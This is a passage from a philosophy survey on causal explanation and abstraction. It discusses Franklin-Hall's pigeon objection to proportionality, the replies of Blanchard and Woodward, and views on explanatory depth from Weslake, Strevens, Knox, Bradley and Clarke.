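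But colour isn't the only thing that can make a pigeon peck. Suppose that this pigeon would also have pecked if somebody had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Consider a variable that equals 1 if any of these things happens or the target is red, and 0 otherwise. It still matches the pecking one-to-one, and it covers circumstances that "red or not" leaves out. With exhaustivity added, proportionality therefore recommends this explanation:

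- The pigeon pecked because it saw a red target, or got food, or was tickled, or had its brain stimulated.

Nearly every outcome could have come about in more than one way. A vase can break because of a bat or dynamite. An ecologist who followed the requirement would explain the shortage of rabbits by "many foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens". Scientists don't explain particular events like this. Franklin-Hall says such explanations induce "a kind of explanatory hypoxia", because they reveal so little about what actually happened.

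Interventionists thus face a dilemma. If they leave exhaustivity out, they cannot use proportionality to choose between levels, and if they include it, proportionality leads them to a level far too high. They could try to restrict which possibilities an explanation has to cover, but Franklin-Hall requires only that the possibilities be consistent with the laws of physics, and doubts that anyone can easily justify a narrower limit. Changing the wording doesn't help either. "A red target was shown, or no red target was shown" covers every case, but it wrongly implies that the pigeon would not have pecked without a red target, since stimulating its brain would also have made it peck.

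She then considers balancing exhaustivity against stability under changes in background conditions. Red targets cause pecking only if there is light and the nerve pathway from the eye is intact. Food may need moving air to carry its smell. The lumped relation holds only if the conditions for all its routes are met, so it is less stable than the relation between redness and pecking. Balancing exhaustivity against stability might then favour a moderately abstract variable.

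But we can also build the background conditions into the variable. Let *C*₁, …, *Cₙ* be the different causes of pecking, and let *B*₁, …, *Bₙ* be the conditions that each needs in order to work. Define

*L* = 1 if (*C*₁ and *B*₁) or (*C*₂ and *B*₂) or … or (*Cₙ* and *Bₙ*), and *L* = 0 otherwise.

Now *Peck* = *L* holds in any background, because *L* includes the background. Nothing is left to trade off, as the table shows.

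| Values of the cause variable | One-to-one with pecking? | Covers every cause of pecking? | Holds in any background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet; cyan | yes | no | no |
| One value for each shade | no | no | no |
| Red; any other colour | yes | no | no |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation; none of these | yes | yes | no |
| Any cause together with its conditions; anything else | yes | yes | yes |

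The only variable that meets all three requirements amounts to "the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks". Franklin-Hall compares it with Molière's joke about a doctor who says opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to make people sleepy.

### Blanchard's reply

Blanchard thinks this argument gives interventionists the wrong reason for valuing exhaustive explanations. For an interventionist, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red or not" is better than "scarlet or cyan" because it gives all the same answers and more. The lumped variable would have to improve on "red or not" in the same way, but it doesn't.

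Suppose the experimenter had made the target green and done nothing else. Anyone who knows that *Peck* = *Red* can work out that the pigeon would not have pecked. Someone who has only the lumped explanation can't, because it leaves open whether somebody was also tickling the pigeon. They know only what would have happened if an intervention had ruled out all the causes together. The explanation by redness doesn't include that information, so each explanation answers a what-if question that the other doesn't.

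One might object that nobody was feeding or tickling the pigeon, so making the target green would have changed the lumped variable from 1 to 0, which looks like a way of intervening on it. Blanchard replies that an intervention on a variable has to take control of it away from its usual causes. Making the target green takes control of the colour but leaves the feeding and tickling to their usual causes. The lumped variable would therefore have changed without an intervention on it.

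The reply depends on the interventionist view that an explanation identifies what would have changed the outcome in the actual situation, where the other conditions for not pecking were already in place. If explanations were supposed to identify conditions that guarantee the absence of pecking, the lumped variable would do better, because a pigeon shown a green target might still peck if someone tickled it.

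This needs some adjustment when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. If somebody had tickled the pigeon while it looked at the red target, changing the colour alone would not have stopped it from pecking. Interventionists then count redness as a cause because changing the colour would have made a difference in a suitable alternative situation, such as one without the tickling. Blanchard argues that "red" still carries information about that situation which the lumped explanation omits.

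He therefore revises exhaustivity so that an explanation improves only by covering *alternatives* to the circumstances it already covers, meaning circumstances that can't occur together with them. Crimson is an alternative to scarlet because a target can't be both, but tickling is not an alternative to a red target because the pigeon could get both. So "red" improves on "scarlet or cyan" by covering the other shades of red, but the lumped variable does not improve on "red" by covering tickling.

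So far this shows only that the lumped explanation is no better than the explanation by redness. To show that it is worse, Blanchard adds a principle he calls Specificity. The lumped explanation leaves open that the pigeon pecked because somebody tickled it. This suggests that preventing the tickling might have stopped the pecking, when in fact it would have made no difference. The explanation by redness avoids this fault because, although it leaves open whether the target was scarlet or crimson, changing either to a colour other than red would have stopped the pecking. Similarly, "the rock was faster than 3 metres per second" explains why Suzy's window broke better than "the rock was faster than 3 metres per second or a bomb went off nearby".

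Blanchard's argument relies heavily on specificity. The lumped explanation contains no false claim about what would have happened, and the explanation by redness also leaves questions open, such as what food would have done, so Blanchard has to count a misleading suggestion as worse than an unanswered question. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how someone could have prevented this particular peck, since the lumped explanation directs attention to several causes that weren't operating. It is less reasonable for understanding pecking in general, and Blanchard agrees that a list of all the causes is a perfectly good answer to why pigeons peck.

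### Woodward's reply

Woodward replaces (P) with a simpler condition, (P\*), for comparing causal claims that all meet the minimal interventionist condition but describe the causes of the same outcome with different variables. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully exhibit the patterns of dependence that hold for that outcome. A claim can fall short by implying a dependence that doesn't exist or by omitting one that does. The comparison covers only explanations that somebody can actually produce.

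(P\*) deals with both counterexamples. "Scarlet or cyan" omits what the pigeon would do if shown any other colour, so "red or not" is better. Sober and Shapiro's function represents exactly how *Y* depends on *X*, so there is nothing wrong with explaining *Y* = 6 by *X* = 3.

Woodward distinguishes two ways of reading the claim that red targets, tickling and brain stimulation cause pecking. It can involve three variables, each with its own arrow to pecking in a causal graph, or one lumped variable that combines them and has a single arrow. The version with three arrows contains more information. If we blindfold the pigeon, we break the connection between colour and pecking but leave the others intact. We can represent this by deleting one of the three arrows, but we can't represent it in the graph with a single arrow.

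Keeping the variables separate also matters for learning about causes from data. Suppose target colour and tickling are independent. If we then see the pigeon peck at a green target, it becomes more likely that somebody has tickled it. Methods for discovering causal structure use such patterns, which disappear if we record only whether at least one cause was present. Woodward adds that a researcher who wanted a statistical model of pecking would normally include the causes as separate variables.

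The two replies answer somewhat different questions. Woodward mainly asks what makes the pigeon peck in general. He says if a red target alone caused a particular peck, it is arguably irrelevant that tickling would also have worked. Blanchard's argument is about that particular peck, and he regards Woodward's reply as complementary to his own.

Franklin-Hall had already considered an explanation with separate arrows and had objected that it would not favour "red" over "scarlet". If only the graph as a whole has to be exhaustive, it could just as well include the colour variable "scarlet or cyan". One answer draws on Woodward's account of distinct variables, on which two variables are fully distinct if every combination of their values is logically and conceptually possible. A graph with "scarlet or cyan" would need further variables for crimson, green and every other shade, and these would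 not be distinct from it, because a target can't be scarlet and crimson at once. The colours therefore belong together in one variable. But that variable could still list every shade, so this answer doesn't favour "red" over the full list.

Her other objection is that, once we allow ourselves to compare different graphs, one that describes the mechanism inside the pigeon will answer more questions. Woodward again replies only that people may stop at the coarse variable when the detail is conditionally irrelevant.

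### Where the separate variables come from

Both replies treat target colour, feeding and tickling as separate variables, and the shades as values of one variable. The requirement that variables be logically independent explains part of this division, but it can't explain all of it. We could replace the tickling variable with a new one, *U*, which equals 1 if either the target is red or somebody tickles the pigeon, but not both. *Red* and *U* are logically independent, since all four combinations of their values are possible. If we ignore the other causes, *Peck* is 1 exactly when *Red* or *U* is 1, just as it was 1 exactly when *Red* or *Tickle* was 1.

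On the actual occasion, the target was red and nobody tickled the pigeon, so *Red* and *U* were both 1. If *Red* is changed to 0 while *U* stays at 1, the target is green and somebody tickles the pigeon, so it still pecks. With these variables, changing only the colour variable would not have stopped the pecking, so they do not give the answer Blanchard relies on.

The natural response is that *U* is a bad variable, because changing the colour while keeping *U* fixed requires two actions, swapping the card and tickling the pigeon. But someone who started with *Red* and *U* could say that swapping the card alone changes two variables. To reject their description, we need to know what counts as one change. Woodward has proposed that variables should be well-defined targets for single interventions, and should be separated if they work through distinct pathways. As *Proportionality in Causation,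 Part II* points out, this still requires precise criteria for what counts as one intervention or one pathway. Woodward says he has no general account of when to combine variables and when to keep them apart.

The same difficulty arises for ordinary abstract variables. According to the survey, the philosopher Ezra Rubenstein objects that Blanchard's criterion threatens to count many ordinary causes as disjunctive. Blanchard considers a version of this worry. "A red stimulus" might mean that a certain tile was red, or that his shirt was red, and so on for every red object, although only the tile made a difference. He replies that the phrase refers to the particular object the pigeon saw and describes it as red.

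This reply is harder to give for the ecologist's foxes. Suppose there are three foxes, A, B and C, and the rabbits decline if at least two of them hunt in the area. "At least two foxes hunted there" is true if A and B hunted, or A and C, or B and C. In fact A and B hunted. Keeping either of them away would have saved the rabbits, but bringing in C would have changed nothing. Specificity therefore favours "A and B hunted there" over "at least two foxes hunted there", even though the ecologist seems right not to care which foxes they were.

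We can avoid this result by starting with the number of foxes as a single variable. Its values exclude one another, so "at least two" groups alternatives just as "red" does. But an experimenter could remove each fox separately, so the individual foxes are as distinct as feeding and tickling. The detailed description we start from therefore determines whether "at least two foxes" is a good abstraction or a lumped variable.

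Blanchard accepts a similar result in a mathematical example. In a town of four islands joined by bridges, nobody can cross every bridge exactly once and return to the start if any island has an odd number of bridges. He thinks a full explanation of why a particular town has no such route should give this general rule and also identify the islands with an odd number of bridges. If he treated the foxes the same way, he would add their identities to the threshold and so give up the preference for the abstract variable.

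Woodward's reply has a related problem. Once we know that at least one of the causes of pecking is present and working, which one it is makes no further difference. The individual causes are then conditionally irrelevant given the lumped variable, just as the molecules of a gas are, almost without exception, given its temperature and volume. Yet he wants to keep the causes of pecking separate and use temperature in place of the molecules. The whole reason can't be that the causes of pecking can be changed independently, since molecules can also move independently. Perhaps the relevant difference is that changing one molecule hardly affects the pressure, while changing the colour of the target can decide whether the pigeon pecks. This would justify using temperature, or a fox population large enough that one fox hardly matters, but it makes the choice of variables a matter of degree.

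### Natural properties, control and similarity

One way to choose variables without relying on interventions comes from David Lewis, who held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real divisions in the world. Being red might be fairly natural, while being red or tickled or fed would not be. Franklin-Hall doubts that this helps much, because if we read the natural properties off successful sciences, we come close to recommending whatever variables scientists already use. Blanchard adds that it is unclear how anyone could find out which properties are natural, and that the idea fits poorly with Woodward's aim of avoiding heavy metaphysical commitments. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* argues instead that naturalness is no more mysterious than laws of nature or facts about what would have happened, which theories of causation use freely.

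Naturalness may also give the wrong verdicts. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at red and at yellow. Physicists then discover that red and yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon, though the pigeon's eye responds only to the frequency of light. "Red or yellow" now looks like a fairly natural property, but the discovery doesn't seem to make it a better explanation of the pecking. The survey credits this type of objection to Verónica Gómez Sánchez. It also questions whether naturalness could explain why "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" seems at least as good as "Socrates died because he drank some poison", since drinking poison is not clearly less natural than drinking hemlock.

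John Campbell makes the more practical suggestion of preferring control variables, whose values people can manipulate. We can often change what a person does by talking to them, but we can't easily do it by adjusting their neurons, so his proposal would favour psychological explanations of behaviour. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level of explanation would then depend on the technology of the day, and that astrophysicists explain events that nobody can manipulate. She also finds it unclear how the proposal applies to the pigeon. An experimenter with a stack of coloured cards can control the exact shade, whether the target is red, and whether anyone tickles the pigeon, so control alone wouldn't favour "red" over the full list of shades.

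*Cohesive proportionality* (Rubenstein 2023) uses similarity instead. The shades form a space in which orange lies between red and yellow, and scarlet is closer to crimson than to cyan. Whether a property is cohesive or disjunctive depends on the structure of the region it occupies in such a space, not on how we describe it. "Red or orange" is cohesive although it contains "or", and an invented word that meant "red or green" would still express a disjunctive property. Causes should then be as general as possible while remaining cohesive. This requirement would exclude the lumped variable, and fits the different reactions to grouping the reds and to grouping 3 with 22.

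The proposal still needs a measure of cohesion and an account of where the similarities come from. The survey describes one view in which they come from fundamental physics and another in which each science supplies its own. The second view suits economics and psychology better, because the same economic process can be realized in physically very different ways.

Rubenstein argues that the interventionist replies fail unless they also use cohesion. In his example, a pigeon has learned to peck at both red and green targets. A target can't be wholly red and wholly green, so the test of distinct variables doesn't separate the two colours, and Blanchard's exhaustivity favours "red or green" over "red rather than blue". Rubenstein thinks redness should still count as the cause when the target is scarlet. Someone who judges explanations by their what-if answers can reasonably disagree, since turning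 the target from red to green would not have stopped the pigeon from pecking. The example is a problem for them only if there is some reason, apart from what-if answers, for explanations to avoid grouping unlike things.

### "Red" and the full list of shades

Even if we grant the interventionists their choice of variables, (P\*) permits "red" but does not require it, because the full list of shades satisfies (P\*) equally well. Woodward says the strongest objection to the list is that it is less economical, and he finds proportionality interesting in large part because it allows people to use coarse variables without requiring them to.

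The detailed variable can even be preferable. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a commentary on Woodward's later work, Hitchcock imagines a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls because its hook can hold only 20. We can explain the fall by the exact weight, together with a rule that gives the result for every weight, or by the fact that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. Both explanations satisfy Woodward's condition. But Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it also helps to explain other things, such as how much the picture costs to ship and whether he can lift it, while the 20-pound threshold is specific to this hook.

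In a reply to Hitchcock, Woodward agrees that explaining several outcomes together may require a more detailed variable than explaining any one of them. He adds that some groups of coarse variables avoid this problem. Temperature, pressure and volume, for example, are each detailed enough to explain the others, so a physicist who studies them doesn't need to switch to a finer description for each new outcome.

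Hitchcock's picture example also shows that the tie can break for a single outcome. If we know that the picture weighs 32 pounds, we can tell that it would have stayed up on a hook that could hold 40 pounds, but we can't tell if we know only that it weighs more than 20. Likewise, to say whether the pigeon would have pecked if it had learned to peck only at crimson, we need to know that the target was scarlet, not just that it was red. "Red" and the list of shades tie only when we change the target's colour and keep the pigeon's training the same.

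Interventionists who share Blanchard's doubt about giving up the preference for "red" over the list could try restricting clause (b) to groups whose members resemble one another. Combining scarlet with crimson would then improve an explanation, but combining 3 with 22 would not. The explanation that uses "red" would still answer no what-if question that the list leaves unanswered, so the preference for it would rest on similarity and not on the what-if standard.

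## Is abstraction part of explanatory depth in its own right?

If "red" explains the pecking better than the full list of shades does, its advantage can't come from its answers to what-if questions, because the list gives the same answers. Defenders of the independent-value view have proposed two other sources of the advantage, which are how widely an explanation applies and whether it leaves out details the outcome did not need. Both ideas go back to older examples in which a detailed physical explanation seems to miss what matters.

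### The peg, the rabbit and the glass

Hilary Putnam's example is a square peg with 1-inch sides that will not go through a round hole 1 inch across. In principle, we could describe every particle in the peg and the board and derive from the laws of physics that the peg never gets through. We could also point out that both objects are rigid and that the peg is wider than the hole, since it measures about 1.41 inches from corner to corner. Putnam thought the geometrical explanation was clearly better, and he denied that the derivation from physics explains the fact at all. The example is meant to show that leaving out what doesn't matter can improve an explanation. Here, that is everything about the peg's material except its rigidity.

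Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), asks why a particular rabbit got eaten. An ecologist answers that there were many foxes. A more detailed answer is that the rabbit passed through the capture space of fox *f*, the area within which *f* could catch it. Garfinkel objects that the detailed answer explains why the rabbit was eaten by *f* rather than by another fox, when we wanted to know why it was eaten rather than surviving. He argues that only the ecologist's answer explains this, because with so many foxes, a rabbit that avoided *f* might well have met another.

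Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, replies that Garfinkel's detailed explanation has hardly any detail. A complete one would give the positions of the rabbit and all the foxes, say 200, and contrast this with a situation with only nine foxes. That does explain why the rabbit got eaten rather than surviving. Similarly, we can contrast the actual arrangement of the peg's particles with one that forms a round peg narrow enough for the hole.

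Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit drew a more careful conclusion from an example in which water boils in a sealed glass container until the glass cracks. One particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to crack it, but the boiling ensured that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures that the hardware will do something without itself being one of the parts that do it. An explanation that cites the molecule is a process explanation. It leaves out something we learn from the program explanation, which is that the glass would have cracked even if that molecule had missed.

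Jackson and Pettit therefore want to keep both explanations, a position they call explanatory ecumenism. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, describe a bushfire similarly. A lightning strike explains the fire at the level of weather, the effect of climate change on extreme weather explains it at the level of climate, and neither explanation excludes the other.

It is less clear that the program explanation contains information that a complete process explanation lacks. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, points out that "it would have happened anyway" can be true for irrelevant reasons, such as somebody standing by with a hammer. To exclude such cases, Jackson and Pettit require the claim to be true because of the nature of the actual causal history. But a full microscopic description of that history includes all the other fast molecules, so it includes whatever makes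 the claim true.

Weslake argues that extra information can't be what makes coarse explanations deeper. A complete physics already has the information about what would have happened in other circumstances, and he thinks that information about how the coarse description corresponds to the detailed one isn't explanatory. He says the same of simplicity and ease of understanding. So, unlike Jackson and Pettit, he needs coarse explanations to have some advantage other than the information they provide.

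### The generality of a whole explanation

Weslake uses "autonomy" for the view that other sciences can provide deeper explanations than fundamental physics on at least one dimension of explanatory depth that matters in some contexts. "Fundamentalism" is the denial of autonomy. Autonomy is a modest claim, since it allows that physics can explain everything and does better on every other dimension. Weslake assumes that a theory of depth should make room for autonomy, because he finds it attractive in itself and thinks it fits the way scientists work. He also believes that a complete physics would answer every what-if question, so he concludes that a theory which measures depth only by those answers leads to fundamentalism.

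To find the missing dimension, Weslake separates the facts that an explanation cites about a case from the generalization that connects them to the outcome. Suppose we want to explain the present configuration of the planets by their positions and momenta at some earlier time. We could use Newton's laws, Kepler's laws, or the bare generalization that planets in exactly that earlier state always end up in this configuration. All three allow us to derive the outcome, but we could also use Kepler's laws to explain many other configurations, and Newton's laws to explain still more. He calls this kind of generality scope, whereas the what-if standard measures invariance. Scope and invariance are properties of the generalization alone, and the fundamental laws have the most of both.

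Weslake defines an explanation's abstraction as the range of possible situations to which the whole explanation applies, counting both its laws and the facts it cites about the case. His example, taken from Woodward, is a mole of gas that expands into a larger volume *V′* while a heater keeps it at temperature *T*. A microscopic explanation of the new pressure starts from the positions and momenta of about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Its laws hold everywhere, but its starting facts fit only samples with exactly those positions and momenta. A macroscopic explanation cites *T*, *V′* and the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*. The gas law is less general than the microscopic laws, but the explanation as a whole applies to every sample with that volume and temperature.

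Weslake doesn't try to measure these ranges, because both usually contain infinitely many situations. He compares them by inclusion instead. One explanation is more abstract than another if

- it applies in every possible situation in which the other applies, and
- it also applies in some possible situation in which the other does not.

By this test, "red" does better than the full list of shades. The explanation that uses the list includes the fact that the target was scarlet, so it applies only when the target is scarlet. The explanation that uses "red" also applies when the target is crimson. This result doesn't depend on how hard the list is to read, so defenders of independent value get the result they want.

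Abstraction could be too easy to achieve if explanations can be joined with "or". Someone could join Newton's laws to the ideal gas law this way, and the state of the planets to the state of a gas. The resulting explanation would apply to more situations than either original, but nobody would understand the planets any better. Weslake therefore values generality only when it adds nothing redundant. This condition would also exclude tickling from the explanation of a peck that a red target caused.

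Weslake measures an explanation's abstraction by the range of logically possible situations it applies to, including physically impossible ones. If he counted only physically possible situations, the ideal gas law would seem no more abstract than an infinite list, joined by "or", of every microscopic state compatible with the gas's volume and temperature, because both would apply to exactly the same samples. Weslake argues that the gas law would also hold if molecules obeyed Newtonian mechanics, which is logically possible but physically impossible because molecules in fact obey quantum mechanics. A list of quantum states would not apply to Newtonian gases, so the gas law is more abstract on his measure.

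He accepts that some coarse explanations have no extra range of this kind. Such an explanation is exactly as deep as a detailed one that lists every alternative, and if we still prefer the coarse one, the reason is not that it explains better. So he could treat "the target was scarlet or crimson or …", continued through all the reds, as equal in depth to "the target was red". Both would still be deeper than an explanation that cites the exact shade.

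### Do physically impossible systems matter?

Woodward can't see why the behaviour of impossible systems should deepen an explanation of an actual one. He imagines a world in which little men push molecules around so that the gas law holds. This seems logically possible, but it is hard to believe that it adds anything to our explanation of the pressure in a real cylinder. Likewise, there might have been silicon creatures whose minds worked exactly as everyday psychology describes. That possibility seems to have no bearing on how well everyday psychology explains what people do.

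On Weslake's definition, one extra situation is enough to make an explanation more abstract. The gas law would therefore count as deeper than the quantum explanation even if the little men were the only case in which the gas law applied and the quantum explanation didn't. So it wouldn't help Weslake to reply that he never credits the gas law with each impossible system separately, and that the little men are just a strange case in a range that also includes sensible ones.

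Weslake could exclude the little men by counting only possibilities that resemble the actual case in certain general ways. He comes close to this when he discusses the peg, whose geometrical explanation he takes to hold in all possible worlds that share some basic laws about rigid bodies. But he would then have to say which features a possible world must share with ours, and the natural answer is the features that matter to the outcome. Relevance would then determine how deep an explanation is, but Weslake considers it an advantage of his account that it doesn't need to tie depth to relevance.

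Woodward also offers his own description of the gas, on which any theory of molecules with certain generic features leads mathematically to the ideal gas law. Quantum mechanics has these features, and so do some roughly Newtonian models. We can therefore explain the pressure by the generic features and ignore the rest of quantum mechanics, which is conditionally irrelevant once we fix those features. But the generic features explain the pressure because they are true of actual gases. The Newtonian models are relevant only because they share these features with the true theory.

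Weslake could accept all of this and still claim that an explanation that stops at the generic features is deeper than one that adds the quantum details. Woodward's description is compatible with this claim but doesn't support it, since conditional irrelevance shows only that the explanation is no worse without the details.

One way to support it is to allow what-if questions about the laws of nature, such as whether the pressure would have been the same if molecules had obeyed Newtonian mechanics. Interventionists don't normally count such questions, because no intervention on a gas changes the laws. Someone who knows how the gas law follows from the generic features can answer the question about Newtonian molecules, while someone who has only a quantum calculation can't. Counting such questions would give impossible systems a clear role in explanation. But it would make abstraction valuable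 for the what-if answers it supports, which is a version of the derivative view.

Weslake's main argument is that abstraction best explains why autonomy is true. Bradley calls this circular, because someone who denies autonomy has nothing to explain. The charge is fair if the argument is meant to persuade a fundamentalist, though Weslake says he takes autonomy for granted. He also has some independent evidence from scientific practice. The chemist Roald Hoffmann, for example, says rough qualitative models help chemists understand things in a way that more precise computer models don't, and scientists often give up some accuracy for generality. But people with limited time and memory would do these things even if abstraction had no value of its own, so the evidence supports independent value only if saving time and memory can't explain the practice.

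### Removing what the outcome did not need

Michael Strevens gives relevance the central place that Weslake tries to do without. He calls his theory the kairetic account, from a Greek word for a decisive moment, and sets it out at length in *Depth* (2008). To find out what explains an event, we

1. start with a true and detailed description of its causes, together with laws from which the event follows, in a derivation whose steps match the actual causal process,
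2. remove every statement that the derivation can do without,
3. make each remaining statement as weak as we can while the event still follows, and
4. stop when any further weakening would either break the derivation or make the description incohesive.

The facts that remain are the ones that made a difference. A description is cohesive if all the causal processes that would make it true are similar, meaning that we could get from any one of them to any other by small changes without leaving the group. Without the cohesion requirement, the third step would lead to the lumped variable, because an event still follows if we weaken its cause to "this cause or some other sufficient one".

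For the pigeon, we might start with a scarlet target 5 centimetres wide, a lamp of a certain brightness, the state of the bird's eye and nerves, and the very slight gravitational pull of the Moon. The Moon goes first, because the derivation works without it. The exact width becomes "large enough to see", and the brightness becomes a range. The description of the colour then weakens as follows:

| Description of the cause | Does pecking still follow? | Is it cohesive? |
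|---|---|---|
| A scarlet target | yes | yes |
| A red target | yes | yes |
| A red or orange target | no | yes |
| A red target, or tickling | yes | no |

The procedure therefore stops at "red". The pigeon ignores orange, so weakening "red" to include orange would break the derivation. Weakening it to include tickling would combine two processes, one that starts with light reaching the eye and one that starts with a touch on the chin, and no series of similar cases that all end in pecking connects them.

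Strevens's procedure doesn't count what-if answers. The list of shades includes the fact that the pigeon would not have pecked at green, but we don't need that fact to derive that it pecked at the target it saw, so the procedure removes it. The remaining explanation is "the target was red, and this pigeon pecks at red targets". Strictly, this leaves open what the pigeon does with any other colour, so it answers fewer what-if questions than the list does, yet on Strevens's account it is the better explanation.

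When there is a backup cause, a factor can also be relevant even though changing it would not have changed the outcome. Suppose an assistant will tickle the pigeon if the target isn't red. Changing the colour would then not have stopped the pecking, so interventionists need one of their more elaborate definitions to count the colour as a cause. On Strevens's account, we look only at the actual process, in which the assistant did nothing. If we delete the red target from the description of that process, we can no longer derive the pecking, so the colour made a difference.

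The account also handles some cases that cause trouble for proportionality. In Sober and Shapiro's example, *Y* is 6 if *X* is either 3 or 22. Cohesion keeps us from weakening "*X* is 3" to "*X* is 3 or 22", because the values in between lead to other values of *Y*. In the three-fox example, Blanchard's principle favoured naming the two that hunted. Strevens can leave out their names as long as one fox hunts much like another, since swapping fox B for fox C then gives a similar causal process.

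Much depends on how we measure similarity. If causal processes must be physically similar, an economist may not be able to group payments in coins with payments by bank transfer, though they are often the same for economic purposes. If each science has its own standard of similarity, cohesion is no longer an independent check on the variables that science uses.

Even if we settle on a measure, defenders of the derivative view can ask why removing the exact shade improves the explanation, since someone who has the whole list can already see that crimson would have done just as well. Strevens answers that an explanation should cite only what made a difference. This principle is very plausible when the extra fact is plainly irrelevant, like the birth control pills that a man takes, but Woodward's minimal condition already excludes the pills. It doesn't exclude the exact shade, because changing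 the shade to cyan would have stopped the pecking. To exclude the shade as well, we have to accept Strevens's stricter idea of making a difference, which Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, describes as highly controversial.

### Changing the variables

Strevens reaches a coarse description by removing and weakening parts of a detailed one. Eleanor Knox, a philosopher of physics, argues that some good high-level explanations need an extra step, because we can't see what to leave out until we have changed the variables. Her example, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's volume, is a pair of equal masses *m* that slide along a line. A spring of stiffness *k* connects each mass to a wall, and a spring of stiffness *k′* connects the masses to each other. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their displacements from rest, then

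*m* *x*₁″ = −*k* *x*₁ − *k′*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*m* *x*₂″ = −*k* *x*₂ − *k′*(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

where two primes after a variable stand for acceleration. The motion of each mass depends on the position of the other, so neither equation can be solved alone. Knox defines the new variables *η*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *η*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

*m* *η*₁″ = −*k* *η*₁

*m* *η*₂″ = −(*k* + 2*k′*) *η*₂

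Each new variable oscillates independently of the other. The compression of the middle spring at any moment is *η*₂, so we can ignore *η*₁ when explaining it. For example, if *m* = 1, *k* = 1 and *k′* = 4, and we release the masses from rest with displacements of 3 and 1, the compression at time *t* is 2 cos 3*t*. If we start them at 8 and 6 instead, the masses move differently, but the compression is the same at every moment.

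We could not have found this simplification by rounding off *x*₁ and *x*₂, or by dropping one of them, since the compression depends on both. The change of variables omits nothing, because we can recover *x*₁ and *x*₂ from *η*₁ and *η*₂. Abstraction comes in only when we then drop *η*₁. In this report's terms, *η*₂ is still a coarse variable, because each of its values groups many pairs of positions, but it groups them by a relation between the masses rather than by a rougher description of each mass.

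Knox doesn't think the two masses give us a genuinely new level, because *η*₁ and *η*₂ are very sensitive to the exact positions. Her better example is the lobster's stomach, where a network of about ten neurons controls three teeth. The network has two patterns of activity, one in which the teeth squeeze together and one in which they cut and grind. We can explain how a lobster digests a tough meal by saying that the meal stimulates a receptor, which brings on the cutting and grinding pattern. This pattern survives many changes in the individual neurons. It consists in the relative timing of their signals, so we wouldn't find it by describing each neuron more roughly.

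In earlier work Knox took the novelty of such descriptions to lie in the explanations they make possible. She now stresses that the dependence they reveal is a fact about the world. It is certainly a fact that the compression depends only on *η*₂, but this also follows from the original equations, and someone who could solve them at a glance would know it without changing variables. Her examples therefore show that good high-level variables can be hard to find and can correspond to real patterns of dependence, but not that someone who already knows these patterns gains a better explanation by restating them.

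### More information instead of less

Bradley denies that omitting detail is ever good in itself. He argues that we value explanations, like any true beliefs, for how informative they are. The belief that 1 + 1 = 2 is true, but more informative beliefs are better. He measures information by logical strength, so one claim is more informative than another if it entails the other but the other doesn't entail it.

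To explain why people still like to omit details, he divides an explanation into a base, the facts of the case, and a link, a conditional connecting those facts to the outcome. Omitting a detail from the base loses information, but omitting one from the *if* part of the link adds information, because the conditional then covers more cases. In one of his examples, taken from Jackson and Pettit, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, though a cough from anyone would have annoyed him. "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed", but "if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed". The best explanation is therefore that Bob coughed and that the conductor is annoyed if anyone coughs.

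Bradley treats the pigeon in the same way:

- The target was scarlet.
- Scarlet is a shade of red.
- If the target is red, the pigeon pecks.

On Bradley's view, we don't have to choose between "scarlet" and "red", because "scarlet" belongs in the base and "red" in the conditional. This division also answers Franklin-Hall's complaint that an explanation which lumps together every cause of pecking gives too little information about what happened. For Bradley, adding food and tickling to the conditional improves it, provided that the base still specifies what the pigeon actually saw.

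Not every high-level term makes a conditional more informative. "All substances in the cyano group cause death" is stronger than "cyanide causes death". But if "poison" just means something that harms organisms, then "poisons harm organisms" contains no information about the world. Bradley concludes that high-level explanations that use such functional properties, which we define by their effects, are worse than the detailed ones.

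If Bradley is right, abstraction has no value of its own, and the preference for "red" over the list with the exact shade is a mistake, since the list contains everything that "red" does and more. His view also implies that adding any true statement improves a base. Bradley accepts that we explain Socrates' death better if we add that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. He says the addition seems pointless only because we have limited time and interests. He imagines someone who believes that a god called Dexter saves people who drink poison with their right hand. That person would need to know which hand Socrates used before they could understand why he died.

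Clarke takes the opposite view of a similar case. Eve hallucinates because she has taken more than 1,000 milligrams of mescaline. If we add to this explanation that she is a lawyer, we say nothing false, but we suggest that her profession mattered, and Clarke thinks this makes the explanation incorrect. Bradley can say that the suggestion is a fault of conversation and not of explanation. But then we can't tell which true statements about Eve are relevant to her hallucinations by asking which are informative. We need a standard of relevance, and both Woodward and Strevens offer one.

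### Understanding one case or many

Philosophers who agree that abstraction is valuable may mean different things by it. Clarke distinguishes four kinds of abstractness and finds that people have given different reasons for valuing each.

| What makes it more abstract | Example | Reasons to value it |
|---|---|---|
| The generalization covers more individuals | All mammals, not just humans | It unifies more cases, or it is the kind of law that supports induction |
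| The generalization covers more states of the cause | All doses, not just a narrow range | It answers more what-if questions |
| The explanation cites a logically weaker fact | "Over 1,000 mg", not "exactly 2,500 mg" | It conveys more what-if answers, or it isolates what made a difference, or it fits more cases |
| The explanation is easier to take in | *Q* > *W*, not (√*Q* + √*W*)(√*Q* − √*W*) > 0 | People can see the what-if answers more easily |

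The two formulas in the last row are equivalent and describe a gas whose energy rises when the heat *Q* it receives exceeds the work *W* it does. Clarke agrees with the economy view here, because he thinks the simpler formula gives ordinary people more understanding but would give no extra understanding to a being who found all mathematics effortless.

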